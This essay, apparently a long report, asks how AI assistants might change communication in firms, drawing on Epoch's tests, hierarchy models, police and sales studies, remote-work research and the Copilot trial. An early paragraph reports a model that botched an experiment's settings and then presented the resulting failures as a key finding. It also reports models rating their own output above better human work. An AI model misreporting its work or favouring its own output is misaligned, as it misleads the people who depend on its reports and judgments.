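In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those standards on average. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

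GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An executive who read only the summary of such a report would be misled even if every number in it were right.

Epoch ran another round in November with six newer models, and none reached the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in the article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models had difficulty picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is worrying because a firm might use them to judge its staff's reports.

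These tests cover a few tasks at one unusual organisation, and none involved summarising complaints for a chief executive. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and Epoch now uses AI for part of its chart-making. The scores may also soon be out of date, since the best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

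The AI could also miss some warnings and still do better than the managers it would replace. If a warning has to pass through four managers and each recognises its importance 90% of the time, it reaches the top only 66% of the time. A single AI reader that caught 80% of warnings would do better. But managers have different blind spots, so a warning that one department overlooks may get through in another, whereas a firm that relies on one model could miss the same kind of warning everywhere.

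False alarms are likely to be the bigger practical problem. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 10 matter. An AI system that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others will send up about 509 reports, about 500 of them false alarms. At five minutes each, one day's warnings would take about 42 hours to read. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the total to about 59 reports and the reading time to about five hours. Delivering the original 509 faster would not reduce the time needed to read them.

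## The case for a small gain: what does not travel down the firm

If the head of a firm makes a sound decision from good information and sends it to every employee within a second, a sceptic can still doubt that they will act on it together. The order about the Vietnamese hamlets went wrong even though it travelled by radio. Even an instruction that arrives word for word may go unread, or may not suit the place where people have to carry it out.

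### What each layer changes

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, set out the classic account of how instructions weaken on the way down. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is a at every step, and an instruction changes hands h times, then

share of the original intention carried out = a^h

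If each layer of managers carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, a firm with four layers carries out about 66% of what its head intended, and a firm with two carries out 81%. Williamson thought this cumulative loss was the basic reason firms stop growing.

He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had each copied the previous person's sketch. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that the participants were often pleased with their work and believed they had left out only unimportant details. Managers who distort an instruction may be just as unaware that they have done so.

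If output depends on how much of the intention survives, the formula implies that going from four layers to two raises output by 23%, provided that 90% of an instruction is still carried out at each step. That is nearly twice the 12.5% that a firm with 4,096 front-line workers would gain just by employing fewer managers. But with two layers in that firm, each manager must supervise 64 people instead of 8, and so has an eighth as much time to explain an instruction to each person and check the result. If the fraction carried out at each step falls from 90% to 81%, the 23% gain disappears, because 81% of 81% is 66%, the same share that survives four layers at 90%.

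AI might do more good by correcting errors in instructions as they pass down the firm than by removing layers of management. Every employee could read the original instruction and ask an assistant about it, so a misunderstanding in the second layer need not reach the fourth. Williamson assumed that nobody further down corrects an error. The economists Marris and Mueller objected that monitoring could do so, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no monitoring can make a copy of an instruction more faithful than the original. But to correct an error, a copy only has to be more faithful than the one before it, and an employee who can look up the original can produce such a copy.

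If garbled wording causes half the loss at each step and AI eliminates the garbling, each step preserves about 95% of the intention and four steps preserve about 81%. Removing two layers would preserve as much if it caused no loss of attention.

The other half of the loss has different causes. A warehouse manager may understand that head office wants lower stocks and still keep the shelves full, because customers complain to her when something runs out. Most instructions also have to be made more specific as they move down the firm. A machinist can't act on "Cut warranty costs by 10%" until somebody decides which part to redesign or which supplier to drop, and that decision still has to be made if an assistant delivers the original sentence straight to the machinist.

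*Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* suggests that the loss also depends on what the firm is trying to control. The study combined 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Output control, or judging people by their results, passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Behaviour control, or supervising how people do the work, showed almost no consistency between levels. The study attributes this to local conditions, which it says determine how supervisors control behaviour. If so, firms could already pass down a sales target quite well without AI, and better communication wouldn't help much with methods that need to differ between departments.

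### Cheap to send, expensive to read

In a talk published in 1971, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018), a blogger's notes on the talk, credits Simon with moving the discussion from the supply of information to the attention it uses up.

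In the firm with 4,096 front-line workers and 585 managers, a message to everyone that takes three minutes to read uses 234 hours of working time. Its author may have spent half an hour writing it, or perhaps five minutes with AI. If 20 head-office departments each send one such message every working day, each employee spends five hours a week reading them. That is two and a half times what the Copilot trial suggests an assistant saves. Each department has little reason to send fewer messages, because it only has to budget for the time it spends writing them.

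AI can read messages as well as write them, so it could also reduce the time people spend reading. Simon's test was that a system that processes information relieves people only if it takes in more than it passes on, which *Information and Attention* sums up as listening and thinking more and talking less. An assistant that reads those 100 messages a week and passes on five would meet this test, cutting reading time from five hours to 15 minutes. That would be a real gain, but the firm could have had most of it without AI by sending fewer messages.

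Filtering is riskier when people have to act together. Suppose ten teams must all switch to a new part on the same day, and each team's assistant has a 95% chance of passing on the notice. The chance that all ten teams see it is 60%. That rises to 90% if each assistant is 99% reliable, and to 99% if each is 99.9% reliable. Head office could mark the notice so that no assistant can hold it back, but the mark will work only while it is rare. Every department will think its own messages deserve the mark, so somebody has to refuse most requests for it.

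Acting on a message usually takes far longer than reading it. A team with ten spare hours this week can't carry out three instructions that need ten hours each, even if it understands all of them. AI could warn head office of the clash before the third instruction goes out, which would be more useful than delivering that instruction faster.

### How a better-informed boss can weaken initiative

Close direction from the centre can also change what employees bother to find out. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal usually approves what a well-informed employee recommends, for fear of choosing something worse. This gives the employee real authority without formal authority, and therefore a reason to investigate.

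In their model, the boss and the employee both look for a good project. With probability E, the boss learns enough to choose for herself and picks the one she likes best. The employee's proposal goes ahead only if she hasn't learned enough, so his reward for finding a project is proportional to 1 − E.

The table uses invented numbers. The boss's favourite project is worth 100 to the firm, and the employee's is worth 90 on average. The employee finds his project with probability 0.9 × (1 − E), so the expected value to the firm is 100E + 81(1 − E)².

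| Chance that the boss knows enough to choose | Chance that the employee finds a project | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 81 |
| 25% | 68% | 71 |
| 50% | 45% | 70 |
| 75% | 23% | 80 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

An AI system that raises the boss's chance of knowing enough from 0% to 50% makes this firm worse off, even if the system is free, because the employee's search effort falls faster than the boss's knowledge rises. Her chance must exceed about 77% before the firm does better than it did when she knew nothing. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that bosses should keep control of decisions on which they are very well informed, because the employee's initiative then matters little. On this account, the danger comes from AI that gives bosses enough information to encourage interference but too little to replace what employees would have discovered.

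An overworked boss has an advantage in the model because employees know she has no time to overrule most of their proposals. Aghion and Tirole even show that, in a sense, the best organisations always have overloaded bosses. Faster summaries would reduce the time employees wait for a manager, but they would also give her time to rework proposals she used to approve.

The employee may respond by telling her less. In one version of the model, he can make her investigation easier by sharing what he knows. Suppose her favourite project would give him half the benefit of his own favourite, and he has a 60% chance of finding his own and getting it approved if she stays uninformed. He then does better by keeping quiet. Tighter control can therefore reduce the information that managers get from employees.

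These results apply to work in which nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking improves behaviour when everyone already agrees on what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Their basic model also leaves out bonuses, which could restore some of the employee's effort. A boss can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, although that takes more restraint when she can see everything on a screen.

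### Fitting one plan to different places

A multinational can save money by selling the same product everywhere, but customers in different regions want different things. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows why a larger gain from a common design does not always mean that headquarters should make more of the decisions.

For example, a washing machine company might have two regional managers, one who wants a 60-litre drum and one who wants a 70-litre drum. Headquarters wants a single model and plans to average the sizes they report. The first manager expects the second to report 70, so she reports 50 to bring the average down to 60. The second expects her to report 60, so he reports 80 to bring the average up to 70. Headquarters soon learns not to trust either number. The more it values a common design, the harder it pushes for a compromise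 and the more the managers exaggerate.

If the managers make their own decisions, a greater need to coordinate instead improves communication, because each loses money when the designs don't match and so has a reason to tell the truth and to listen. In the model, managers always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions. But headquarters' advantage in communication shrinks towards nothing as coordination becomes more important. When two similar divisions have closely aligned aims, leaving decisions to their managers works better than central control, however much coordination matters. Central control is best when managers strongly favour their own divisions and the need to coordinate is large.

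In 1923 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, set up a committee where engineers from its largely independent divisions could exchange ideas. The division managers kept their authority, and Sloan wrote that the committee mostly passed information "from one to all". Eighty years later GM's crash investigators didn't learn what its switch engineer knew, so letting people talk across divisions doesn't guarantee that the right people will talk to each other.

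As in Crawford and Sobel's model, a faster channel makes no difference. AI would matter if it could measure regional demand directly. A headquarters that knew both regions' needs would do at least as well as the managers, since it could copy their choices. The case for delegation therefore depends on how much more the managers know about their regions than headquarters does, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to narrow that gap.

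### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

Central direction has sometimes worked with simple technology. Randy Fields founded the Mrs. Fields cookie chain with his wife Debbi, and told Power (2004, *Thought Leader Interview*) that he wanted to put a copy of her in every shop. From about 1985, a program running on small Tandy computers compared each shop's sales with its forecast and suggested changes to the baking schedule. The wider system also helped with staff rotas, supply orders and job interviews.

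Baking cookies suited this approach. Every shop used the same recipes, and the cookies kept for only two hours, so a manager could find out the same day whether the advice was good. The program received information about local conditions as sales figures, which left managers little room to exaggerate. The system also left managers to deal with customers themselves. The 1986 Los Angeles Times article *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe* quotes Debbi Fields as saying that much of the daily work still depended on "judgment calls" in the shops, which she often visited without warning.

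The evidence on results is poor. A history of Park City Group attached to Power's interview reports that district and regional managers cut their paperwork by 60–70%, but Park City Group sells the software, and Randy Fields ran the company. The figure also doesn't measure cookies sold per hour worked.

The chain grew to nearly 800 shops and owned them all. Then, according to the business magazine Success, it expanded too far and had to give its lenders nearly 80% of the company. It began to replace employed managers with franchisees, who own their shops. This change suggests that the chain wanted a kind of local effort that central advice had not produced. The debt doesn't prove that the software failed, since a good system can also help a firm open too many shops.

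Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. In 1988 it completed a private satellite network that carried voice and data both ways but video only one way, according to the Walmart Museum. *Will Wal-Mart take over the world?* (Huey, 1989) describes how a buyer could appear on television in every store at once to show staff how to display new items. The network also brought back sales data and approved credit cards in five seconds.

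Huey watched about 100 managers go through a printout of stock and sales at a Friday meeting before Christmas. They found that Walmart was charging $3 a pair for children's corduroy jeans while Kmart sold two pairs for $5, so they changed the price. David Glass, the chief executive, saw that stores had 500,000 sets of cookware, thought they could sell 600,000, and wanted the rest sent out. Such decisions are easy to make centrally because the jeans are the same in every store, the tills count each sale, and the firm can reverse a bad price within days.

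Walmart didn't rely on the satellite alone. Nearly everyone at that meeting had spent Monday to Thursday visiting stores, many of them travelling on the company's 11 planes. Word about the cookware would probably go out by phone. Hourly workers who ran departments could see costs and profit margins that many companies kept from their general managers. They also shared the extra profit if their store beat its target. When a store kept theft and damage below a set level, everyone who worked there received up to $200. These payments gave people a reason to act on what they learned. Ideas also travelled upwards, and it was an hourly worker who suggested having a greeter at the door.

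The satellite can't explain most of Walmart's success. The company had grown by more than 40% a year for almost 20 years, and growth had slowed to 30% by the time Huey was writing. Glass gave much of the credit to its distribution centres. *Lessons in Keeping Business Humming, Courtesy of Wal-Mart U* points to light regulation, which let Walmart build large stores that it could not have built in much of Europe. In *The Causes and Consequences of Wal-Mart's Growth*, Basker (2007) wrote that little was still known about the economic impact of what was then the world's largest company. The case is good evidence that fast central direction can work in retailing, but it doesn't show how much the speed was worth.

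### When the chief executive changes

A firm's priorities often become unclear when a new chief executive arrives, even though its email system stays the same. Changes of chief executive are therefore a useful test of how much communication depends on the technology. In *Communication within Firms*, Impink, Prat and Sadun (2021) studied 102 firms in 21 high-income countries before and after such a change. An email provider supplied monthly totals based on about 500 million emails and 80 million meetings. The totals were broken down by department and rank but didn't include what anyone wrote or said.

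The version published in 2025, *Communication Within Firms*, reports that communication first fell to 20% below its earlier level, then rose to 20% above it about five months after the change. Most of the increase came from communication between departments and between managers and the employees below them.

Impink and colleagues suggest that people share less under a new chief executive because they are unsure of the firm's aims and their own roles, and that they have more reason to work together as the new priorities become clear. That fits the sceptical view that agreement on aims matters more than the speed of communication. But firms often change their strategy, structure or other senior managers when they replace a chief executive, and any of these could alter how much people communicate. Illness or death caused only one of the 102 changes of chief executive, so the study can't separate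 the effect of a new chief executive from the effect of whatever led the firm to appoint one.

The 2022 draft also examined share prices for the 51 listed firms in its sample. Firms where communication increased more had higher market-adjusted returns in the year after the change. More communication may have improved performance, but a capable chief executive or some unrelated event could have raised both. The first explanation is less convincing because returns began to differ immediately after the change, months before communication had recovered. Investors may have recognised a good leader early. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention performance.

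Higher share prices wouldn't mean that people produced more per hour, either. Workers in the Copilot trial spent about 17 hours a week on email and meetings. If a 20% rise in communication increased that time by 20%, they would have fewer than 20 hours of a 40-hour week left for other work, instead of 23. They would have to get about 17% more done in each remaining hour to keep the firm's productivity where it was.

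## What workplace studies found when communication became easier or harder

When firms change how people communicate, they usually change something else too, such as the chief executive, which makes the effect of communication hard to isolate. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where chance, an experiment or a sudden order changed people's contact with one another while their jobs stayed much the same. Several of these cases predate AI assistants, and one of the best comes from a police force.

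### Emergency calls in Manchester

When someone calls the police in Greater Manchester, a handler questions the caller and types a description into a log, then a radio operator reads the log and sends an officer. In *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020) studied nearly a million incidents from November 2009 to December 2011, when handlers and operators worked in four buildings across the city. Each operator covered fixed neighbourhoods, but a computer gave each call to the next free handler in any building, so it was a matter of chance whether the handler and operator shared a room. They did in about a quarter of cases.

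Every handler and operator could exchange electronic messages. When the two were in the same room, they could also talk, and officers reached the incident 2% sooner. But the handler took 2.5% longer to become available for the next call.

Talking helped because some logs were unclear and others were too long. Handlers recorded far more than an operator needed because detectives and other staff would also use the log. Asking the handler for the essentials was often quicker than searching the log for them. Handlers don't seem to have written better logs when the operator was in the same room, since they spent as long on them and wrote opening lines of the same length.

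This help is more worthwhile than the two percentages make it look, because they are shares of very different amounts. The median response took 20 minutes, and 2% of that is 24 seconds. Handlers were unavailable for an average of 69 seconds after a call, and 2.5% of that is less than two seconds. This extra time is so short that most calls probably led to no conversation.

*Face-to-Face Communication in Organizations*, a Microeconomic Insights summary by the same researchers, puts the benefit of sharing a room at about 10% for very urgent incidents and roughly zero for routine ones. In January 2012 the force moved all the handlers into one building and the operators into two others. After the move, pairs who used to share a room took 8% longer (about a minute at the median) on incidents that handlers had classed as possible violent crimes.

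That 8% applies only to pairs who had shared a room. Those pairs had dealt with a quarter of all incidents. If they had also dealt with a quarter of violent crimes, the response to the average violent crime slowed by only about 2%.

The design is strong because neither the staff nor their managers chose who shared a room for a given call. But it can't show whether people gained from hearing each other, seeing each other or asking a quick series of questions, so a telephone call might have worked just as well. The study also measures delay, which is hard to convert into output per hour. Still, a faster response from the same staff is a better service, and there are signs that it had real effects. Crimes still in progress when the handler answered the phone ended sooner if the pair shared a room.

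### Helping a colleague or taking the next call

A handler who stops to explain a log can't answer the phone. Battiston and colleagues describe this trade-off with a model of two queues. A worker's slack is the number of problems they could finish in an hour minus the number that arrive, and the average delay in hours is 1 divided by the slack. If the handler puts an amount x of effort into helping, the handler's slack falls from s₁ to s₁ − x and the operator's rises from s₂ to s₂ + ex, where e measures how effective the help is. The handler picks the x that minimises

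weighted delay = 1 / (s₁ − x) + w / (s₂ + ex)

where w is the importance the handler gives to the operator's delay, compared with 1 for the handler's own.

The table uses invented numbers, with all delays in minutes. Without help, the handler has a slack of 12 and a delay of 5, and the operator has a slack of 4 and a delay of 15. The value of e is 1 in every column except the last, where it is 2.

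| Importance of the operator's delay to the handler | Handler's delay | Operator's delay | Total | Total if help is twice as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| 1/4 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| 1/9 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 |

At a weight of one-ninth, the handler gives no help, and the total delay is a third longer than it needs to be. If help becomes twice as effective, even this handler gives some, and most of the excess delay disappears. Better technology can therefore partly make up for a weak motive to help.

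In Manchester, the effect of sharing a room depended on handlers' incentives. Supervisors judged handlers partly on how long they stayed unavailable, and didn't hold them responsible for response times. In the month of a handler's performance review, sharing a room with the operator no longer sped up the response, according to Microeconomic Insights. Handlers who had just moved to the higher of the two pay grades had little more to gain for a while, and they helped more. For them, sharing a room cut the time to assign an officer by a further 3.4% and increased their own unavailable time by a further 9.3%.

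Response times also fell more when the two workers were of the same sex, were close in age or had often worked together. Sitting at opposite ends of the same room was no better than working in different parts of Manchester. A firm that rewards people only for their own work could get nothing from an excellent new communication channel.

### Why sales staff did not ask for advice

The person who needs help can also be the one who holds back from asking. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at a company whose agents sell television, phone and internet packages to people who call in. The company assigned calls at random, so agents in the same division had equally good opportunities, but an agent at the 75th percentile earned about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. The best agents knew what to ask customers, which products to combine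 and what to offer someone who failed a credit check.

For four weeks in 2017, the researchers paired 653 agents at random within four groups:

- One group filled in worksheets about their sales problems, met to exchange advice and could meet again over a free lunch.
- Another could earn extra pay by raising the pair's joint sales.
- A third had both the meetings and the extra pay.
- The last had partners and saw the pairs' results on display, but had no meetings or extra pay.

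The meetings raised average sales by more than 15%, and the gain lasted for at least 20 weeks after the experiment. Extra pay alone raised sales only while the company offered it. In an earlier working paper, Sandvik and colleagues estimated the gain from meetings at 24%, so its size depends on the analysis. They also found that the meetings raised revenue per hour and that adding the extra pay made little difference.

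The working paper gives good evidence that agents learned from each other. Weak sellers gained most when they had a strong partner, and strong sellers did no worse for helping a weak one. Most of the worksheets contained specific sales advice, and the agents who wrote it down had the largest lasting gains.

Better technology for finding experts would probably have done little here. In surveys, agents said they already knew who the best sellers were and believed that help from them would raise their own pay. One described an "intimidation factor" that had kept her from asking, and said the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best agents. Each agent had been missing out on about $40 a week in pay by not talking to a colleague in the same office. Many managers had expected offering extra pay to work best.

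This gain is much larger than the 2% in Manchester, but it came from spreading know-how. The agents sold alone, so they didn't have to coordinate their work. The company's gain is also larger than the economy's if some customers bought extras they didn't need, or would otherwise have bought a similar package from a rival.

### When everyone went home

In March 2020 Microsoft sent its office staff home to work. Some employees already worked from home, so the pandemic disrupted their lives but didn't change where they worked. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues subtracted the change in these employees' behaviour from the change among people who had worked in the office. The difference estimates the effect of remote work if the pandemic's other effects were the same for both groups.

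Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter, for example from 20% to 15%. Employees also added fewer new contacts and dropped fewer old ones. They sent more emails and instant messages but spent 5% less total time in meetings and calls.

Microsoft employees working remotely could still reach other departments quickly, but they communicated more with the colleagues they already worked with most, perhaps because they no longer ran into anyone else. Yang and colleagues worry that written messages made complex information harder to convey, but they base this on earlier research. They didn't measure output, so the study doesn't show whether losing contact with other groups cut people off from useful knowledge or saved them time on unhelpful exchanges.

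In *Work from Home & Productivity*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022) followed more than 10,000 skilled staff at HCL, an Indian technology company, for 17 months. HCL measured output against monthly goals that supervisors set for each person, such as a number of finished pieces of code that met the client's standards. After staff began working from home in March 2020, they still met almost all their goals but worked much longer to do so. Output per hour fell by 8–19%, depending on the measure of hours.

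More detailed records for 914 employees suggest why.

| Average hours per week | In the office | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and calls | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Uninterrupted blocks of at least two hours | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Remaining time, broken up by interruptions | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Total | 44.7 | 49.0 |

Time in meetings rose by less than an hour. Most of the additional time was in the gaps around short calls, which had become more frequent. If communication caused the loss, it was mainly by breaking up the day, which a count of meeting hours would not show. Staff who had dealt with many colleagues before the move increased their hours by 6.0 a week, compared with 3.5 for the others, which also suggests that coordination had become harder.

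The HCL evidence is weakened by the lack of a comparison group, since everyone at the company went home at the same time. Indian schools also closed that month, which could also have lowered productivity. Gibbs and colleagues reply that productivity fell as soon as people went home, didn't track infections, and dropped even for staff without children. But meetings increased at HCL, while at Microsoft they fell once Yang and colleagues had removed the effect of the pandemic, so the pandemic may have caused some of HCL's extra meetings.

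Another HCL finding depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Gibbs and colleagues report that working from home reduced the number of colleagues each person dealt with, but the raw average rose from 19 to 23. The reduction appears only after they adjust for an upward trend, which they estimate partly from just ten weeks of data before people moved to working from home.

People can do solitary work better at home. Microeconomic Insights describes an experiment at a Chinese call centre in which staff chosen at random to work from home performed better and liked their jobs more. Their work gave colleagues few chances to help each other. The contrast with HCL fits the idea that working apart does the most harm when people depend on one another.

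New ideas may suffer as well. A later study of more than 48,000 HCL employees, *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024), examined suggestions that staff submitted through an online system. People working from home submitted as many suggestions as before, but clients were less likely to rate those suggestions highly. When staff began to divide their time between home and office, the number of suggestions fell by 22%. The fall was steepest in teams where some members came in often and others seldom did, which meant combining conversations in person and on screen. The online system was already in use before the pandemic, so the difficulty was probably in developing ideas with colleagues, not in sending them to managers.

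### Tools that inform and tools that connect

Technology can also change who makes a decision. Ambassadors once had the power to decide on war or peace because asking their government took too long. Now they can ask at once, so they decide much less. Nurses, by contrast, decide more than they used to, because computers let them diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, use these two examples to argue that economists should treat information tools and communication tools separately.

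Their explanation builds on Garicano's model of hierarchies. Suppose a machine develops the same fault 20 times a year. Training its operator to fix the fault costs $1,000 a year, while asking a manager costs $60 a time in lost work, or $1,200 a year, so the firm trains the operator. If a messaging tool cuts the cost of asking to $30 a time, asking costs $600 a year, and the firm has the operator ask the manager instead. If a diagnostic program cuts the cost of training to $400 a year and asking still costs $60 a time, the firm still trains the operator to handle the fault.

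Bloom and colleagues studied who made decisions about matters such as investment, hiring and new products in manufacturing firms in the US and Europe, and who set the pace of work on the factory floor. Plant managers had more freedom in firms that used software that combines data on orders, stocks and machines. Production workers had more freedom in firms that used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less freedom in firms with an intranet, which made it easier to consult people higher up.

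Firms choose their software and their structure together, so these links alone don't prove that one causes the other. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences that individual firms didn't choose. Planning software was more common near Walldorf, the German home of its first major supplier, and telecoms regulation made intranets more expensive in some countries. Both comparisons supported the theory, although firms closer to Walldorf could also differ from others in other ways. The study is also mainly about who makes decisions in firms, not how much they produce.

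Discussions of instant communication tend to leave out the delays that extra questions can cause. In the example, cheaper messages save the firm $400 a year per operator, but each operator also sends the manager 20 more questions. A manager with eight such operators gets 160 more. As in the approvals example, a busy manager's queue could grow much longer, and the $400 doesn't include the cost of waiting.

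### The transatlantic telegraph

The clearest measurement of the value of faster communication comes from the cotton trade. Before a telegraph cable joined Britain and the US in 1866, steamships carried price news between Liverpool and New York, which took about ten days according to the American Economic Association's *Smaller world, better prices* (2018). LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes one jump in British demand that had no effect on the New York market until a ship brought the news on 9 October. Merchants then bid up the price and exported an unusually large amount of cotton.

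In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) compared prices and trade before and after the cable. The price gap between the two cities narrowed and became steadier, and exports rose. Steinwender estimates that the efficiency gain was worth 8% of the value of exports.

That 8% is a poor guide to communication inside a firm. The merchants were independent businesses who made money by acting on the news, so nobody had to persuade them to read it or agree on a plan. The message was a price, which they all knew how to interpret. GM's investigators needed someone to see that a stalled engine, a key and an airbag were connected, and no one stood to profit by telling them. The telegraph also cut delivery time by about ten days, whereas email had removed nearly all of the delivery time inside firms long before AI assistants arrived. The 8% is also a share of one trade's exports,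 not a rise in output per hour.

### When people see each other's answers too often

More contact can also make a group worse at finding new solutions. If everyone can see one member's fairly good answer, the others may copy it and stop looking for a better one. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, used computer simulations to study how solutions spread through networks. Lazer, Jesse Shore and Ethan Bernstein later tested the problem on people.

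In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), groups of three tried to find the shortest route through 25 cities. Each person had 17 attempts. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every attempt, in some after every third attempt, and in some never. In a second set of trials, people could also save their own best route and reload it.

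| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when they could save routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact were clearly better at finding the best route than groups with constant contact. Compared with groups that had no contact, their average route was much better, but their lead in finding the best route was small enough to be chance. Even the person with the best route so far gained from seeing others' routes, because a worse route was often better along some stretch. This worked only if people had spent time apart and come up with different routes.

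Saving routes had much the same effect as constant contact. People's average results improved, but they tried 20–30% fewer different routes, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. A company assistant that always shows staff the best known answer would combine saved solutions with constant contact.

Whether early copying does harm depends on the work. A call centre needs every agent to be competent, so it should spread its best methods as fast as it can. A team designing a new engine needs only one excellent design, so it has more to lose from copying early.

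The experiment is also very different from most office work, because the computer could score every route exactly and nobody's route had to fit with anyone else's. Two engineers who design connected parts and don't speak for a week may produce parts that don't join. A firm could separate teams designing competing engines while keeping the people within each team in close contact.

### Speed, richness and willingness to help

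These studies cover different obstacles to communication, and AI deals with some much better than others. Richness here means how well a channel carries questions, tone and half-formed thoughts.

| Obstacle | Studies | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow messages | Steinwender | Little, unless a person is slow to reply |
| Channels that carry too little | Battiston and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Gibbs and colleagues | It can shorten records and answer questions about them, but can't add what nobody recorded |
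| Reluctance to help or to ask | Battiston and colleagues, Sandvik and colleagues | It can answer without taking a colleague's time or embarrassing the person who asks |
| The cost of knowing what to do | Bloom and colleagues | It lowers this cost, but also lowers the cost of asking a manager |
| Too much copying | Bernstein and colleagues | It could make this worse |

The third row may offer the largest opportunity. In the model of the two queues, a handler who cares equally about both delays gives enough help to cut the total delay from 20 minutes to 15. If an AI system that had listened to the call gave the operator the same help, the handler could go straight to the next caller. The total would fall to 12.5 minutes and would no longer depend on how much the handler cared about the operator or when the next performance review was due. The system would need to understand the call as well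 as the handler did, including anything the caller only implied.

Sales agents could likewise ask an assistant questions they would be ashamed to ask the best seller in the office. The assistant would first need to learn that seller's methods, perhaps from recorded calls. Sellers may object, since part of their pay depends on outperforming their colleagues. In the experiment, though, the best sellers shared their methods when a partner asked them in person, and their own sales did not fall.

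The links that Microsoft's staff lost would be harder to restore with AI. An assistant can answer a question about another department's work in seconds, but only if somebody thinks to ask. It could also send news from other departments unprompted, but unneeded messages would add to the interruptions that seem to have taken up so much of HCL staff's time.

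## What AI has changed in workplace communication so far

The Copilot trial recorded how long office workers spent on email and meetings. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 firms gave Microsoft's assistant to a randomly chosen half of the 7,137 workers for six months. Copilot could summarise an email thread, draft a reply or answer questions about a meeting. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that, in the latest version of the study, people who used Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email, a fall of roughly 17%. They also worked less outside regular hours. The study found no clear change in how many tasks people did or in the kinds of work they took on.

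### How much email time Copilot saved

The trial's basic result is an intent-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone who was due to get Copilot with everyone who wasn't, regardless of who used it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because the keenest users may have handled email differently anyway. In the May 2025 draft, Dillon and colleagues put the intent-to-treat effect at 1.3 hours a week.

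That average includes people who hardly used the tool. To estimate the effect on users, the researchers essentially divide the 1.3 hours by the increase in use that access caused. The May draft counted people as regular users only if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Its figures imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, and 1.3 / 0.36 gives the draft's estimate of 3.6 hours. This method attributes the whole saving to regular users. But more than 90% of the workers with access tried Copilot at least once, and some of the lighter users probably saved time too, so 3.6 hours is probably too high.

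The estimates for users have changed considerably between versions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) counted only minutes spent reading email. The figures from Dillon and colleagues' April 2025 draft onwards cover all time spent on email.

| Version | Average saving per week for everyone given access | Saving per week for users |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (reading only) | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
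| April 2025 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours |
| May 2025 | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Latest | 1.4 hours | About 2 hours |

The estimated effect of access to Copilot has barely changed since April 2025. The estimate for users fell in the latest version, largely because that version defines users more broadly, counting 80% of the people with access. A firm that bought Copilot for everyone should therefore expect to save about 1.4 hours per person per week, not two. That would raise output per hour by about 3.6% if people used the time as productively as the rest of their week.

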